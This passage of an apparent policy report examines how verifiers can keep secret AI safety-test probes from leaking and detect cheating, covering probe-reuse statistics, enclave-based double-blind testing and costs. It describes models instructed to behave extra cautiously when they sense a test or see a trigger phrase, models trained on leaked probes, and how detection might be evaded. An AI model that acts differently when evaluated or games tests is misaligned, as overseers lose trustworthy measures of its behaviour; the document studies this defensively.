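If 14 developers each submit six models a year and each model is tested on a tenth of the pool, a probe gets about eight answers a year. A moving window of 200 answers, like the one that can be used to detect leaked exam items, would take about 24 years to fill.

There are also too few AI models to measure each probe's properties well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models, which they call the largest analysis of its kind, and fitted the same sort of statistical model that exam agencies use, without the guessing term. They then split the AI models randomly into two halves and used one half to find the 25 most discriminating questions in HarmBench. In the other half, those questions had on average only 38% of the discrimination estimated from the first. Adding assumptions about which values were plausible raised this to 76%.

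To get such statistics for its secret probes, a verifier would have to run the probes on all those models, which would reveal them to many developers. It could avoid this by running *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. But these may respond differently from the models it most needs to test.

Good statistical methods would make the pool last longer by reducing the number of probes each test needs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, chosen adaptively, could estimate a model's score on each of three large benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. At ten probes per test, 400 probes would last for 40 tests. However, if the danger is a rare failure, an accurate estimate of the average score isn't enough, because a ten-probe test usually misses such a failure.

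The verifier can look for odd patterns in one model's answers instead of monitoring each probe. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models given hidden instructions to be as cautious as possible because they were being tested. Some were extra cautious on every question, some only on the type of harmful request they usually handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers used a *person-fit* statistic, which flags models that pass hard questions while failing easy ones. With a threshold that would flag 10% of honest models, it caught 90% of the tests in which a model was extra cautious on only one type of request and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of those in which the model was extra cautious on every question, but comparing the model's result with its own earlier result caught 84% of these.

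A model that has trained on some of the probes should produce the same kind of uneven pattern, so the person-fit check is worth running. But the earlier-result check would also flag a model that had become safer. The researchers tested models that were following an instruction, and they note that a model trained to escape detection might succeed. A 10% false-positive rate is reasonable for deciding which models to test again, but a verifier would need much stronger evidence to accuse a state of cheating, just as the USMLE programme needed stronger evidence before it invalidated scores.

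### Comparing used probes with new ones

The comparison between suspect and secure items transfers well to AI probes because it needs only one model. It does require the verifier to have kept some probes that no developer has seen.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) made such a comparison for *guard models*, which screen prompts for harmful content. The researchers tested them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones they wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B classified about 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy dropped by only 6.3 percentage points. Qwen3Guard had probably been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, since both models should have done much worse if the new prompts were just harder.

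A verifier with few probes will have trouble getting such a clear result. Suppose a model fails 5% of 40 used probes and 20% of 40 new ones. The difference of 15 percentage points is about 2.0 standard errors, which is weak evidence. But sending a party probes that it has already seen reveals nothing new to it, so the verifier can use far more of them. With 200 used probes and the same 40 new ones, the difference would be about 3.3 standard errors.

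The new probes must be as hard as the old ones. To check this, the verifier can run both sets on open-weight models released before it first used any of the probes, since these models can't have learned from either set. The new probes should also differ from the old ones in form, because the model with the fish recipes would have passed any number of new questions about road trips.

If a tested party publishes its base model, the verifier can also try the method from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which would involve showing the model a few used probes and checking whether it writes out others. An exact copy of a long, secret probe would be close to proof that the party had trained on it. Matches are less reliable evidence when probes are short and share a structure. All four base models in the paper matched 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a benchmark whose questions come in nearly identical pairs,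 so a model can produce one from the other. The method also fails if the party rewrites the probes before training on them.

### Sanctions against a company or a state

A ban hurts an examinee because a university or hospital won't accept anyone without a score. A company that has to pass a safety test before it can sell its model is in a similar position, but no agency can cancel a state's score. A state that doesn't want others to inspect its models might welcome a ban. The threat of a ban deters a state only if passing the test brings it something it wants, such as access to chips or a rival's promise to accept the same limits.

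*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, an AI testing system modelled on exams like the SAT and GRE. Anyone proven to have leaked questions would face disqualification. With secret probes, organisers would rarely be able to prove a leak, because a developer's records and training data are on its own computers.

Rivals would get more use from another part of PeerBench, in which the people running a test first publish a *hash* of each question. A hash is a short code computed from the question's text that doesn't reveal the text. If a state later complains that the verifier invented an unfair probe to make its model fail, the verifier can publish the probe, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. The state has already seen the probe by then, so the verifier loses little unless it wanted to use the probe on other parties.

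A verifier that suspects a leak can, without proving that one occurred, stop using the probes and give the earlier results less weight.

### Keeping the probes from the tested party

If the verifier ran the model on its own computers, the tested party would never receive the probes, and the verifier wouldn't need to worry about records. But few developers would hand over a model worth billions of dollars, and a state would be even less likely to give one to a rival. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator has received an unprotected copy of a leading company's model to keep a test secret.

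Their alternative, which they published in November 2026, is a *double-blind* test. The developer doesn't see the prompts and the evaluator doesn't see the model. It works as follows:

1. One side starts an *enclave*, a protected part of a cloud computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that the cloud company can't read it.
2. The enclave produces a signed record of exactly which software it is running. Each side checks this against the software they agreed on.
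3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted. Each may hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Each side examines the visible code and approves the test.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should get it. It then shuts down.

The two sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which builds secret keys into the chip. The protection fails if these keys leak. They also have to trust that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against them. They can inspect most of the software, but not the manufacturer's lowest-level code.

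Trask and colleagues tried the design on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The prompts, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, came from a reserve belonging to MLCommons, an industry consortium, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret prompts. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

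The pilot relied on Google more than the design requires. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the record of the enclave's software. Rewriting the model's code using only open components was also too difficult, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. Trask and colleagues describe these gaps and plan to close them. Until they do, an evaluator has to trust Google, although a leak would be harder than with an ordinary API.

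The chips may be the greater obstacle between rival states. The pilot used processors from the American companies Intel and NVIDIA. A Chinese verifier would have to trust that neither company would help the US government read its probes, and an American verifier would have the same doubt about Chinese chips. The pilot also ran on a single NVIDIA processor, whereas the largest models need many machines. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, so the main delay comes from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

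Another advantage of an enclave over an API is that the verifier can reach the model directly. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because their companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those scores are fair for the public service, but they don't measure what the model would do for someone inside the company or for a thief who had stolen it.

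However, the verifier has to make sure that the model in the enclave is the one the developer offers to the public. It can do this with public questions, without using any secret probes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models' answers to 500 questions with answers they had collected earlier, and correctly identified 13 of 14 models.

A model's responses to secret probes need as much protection as the probes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a study that strictly barred storing the text of a restricted benchmark and kept only a hash of each prompt. A scan of the study's files before publication still found 5,669 matches with the benchmark's text, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. A developer that deletes every prompt but keeps the model's reasoning therefore still has much of the test, and a verifier that publishes transcripts to support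 its findings discloses much of it.

### Using each probe once

If a tested party can see the probes, the verifier gets the most reliable results by never sending that party the same probe twice. The objections are that new probes are expensive and that scores from different probes are hard to compare.

At the prices Gierl and Lai cite for exam items, 40 new probes would cost $60,000 to $100,000. Giving each of 14 developers its own probes for six tests a year would take 3,360 probes and cost about $5 million to $8.4 million. If the verifier instead tested all developers on the same six days a year, using one new set of 40 probes each day, it would need only 240, at a cost of $360,000 to $600,000. Some models would have to wait up to two months for a test. Probes about biological weapons would cost more than exam questions because few people are qualified to write them, and a shortage of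 good ideas might limit the number of probes before money did.

Software can write probes more cheaply. Naphade used language models to replace all the prompts in an older public benchmark, with little human review. One model wrote prompts in the style of randomly chosen people, and a second criticised the prompts. But if all the probes come from one generator, developers can train models on its style, just as test-takers can learn the templates behind an exam's questions.

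Naphade's results also show why comparing scores is difficult. On English prompts, the average safety score of 14 models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower on the new prompts than on the old ones. But the change ranged from a drop of 0.20 for DeepSeek V3.2 to a rise of 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Kimi K2 scored higher than Grok 4.3 on the old prompts (0.81 to 0.74) but lower on the new ones (0.62 to 0.72). Adding 0.06 to each model's new score therefore wouldn't make the old and new scores comparable. The new prompts may have been harder for some models than for others, or some models may have been trained on the old prompts, which were public.

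An exam agency would solve the problem by reusing some old items as an anchor, but a party that records everything would soon know those items. The verifier could instead keep the same open-weight models on its own computers and run every new set of probes on them. These models don't learn from being tested, so any change in their scores must come from the probes or from chance. Adjusting scores this way would be rough, because a new set can be harder for one model and easier for another, but it wouldn't reveal any probes.

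Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring and replacing a fixed fraction of the questions in every round. The choice of which questions to replace makes a large difference. If the verifier replaces 40 of its 400 probes at random after each test of 40, a party that takes every test will eventually know about 47% of the probes in each new one. If the verifier instead replaces the 40 it just used, the party will know none of them. Both methods require 40 new probes per test.

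Reuse still makes sense in some situations. A probe that one state has recorded is still secret from a rival that can't see the records. The verifier can also reuse probes on open-weight models that it runs itself, and in enclaves that both sides trust. Otherwise, reusing 40 probes saves the verifier at most about $100,000 a test at exam prices, but the score may then rise because the developer has kept good records of earlier probes.
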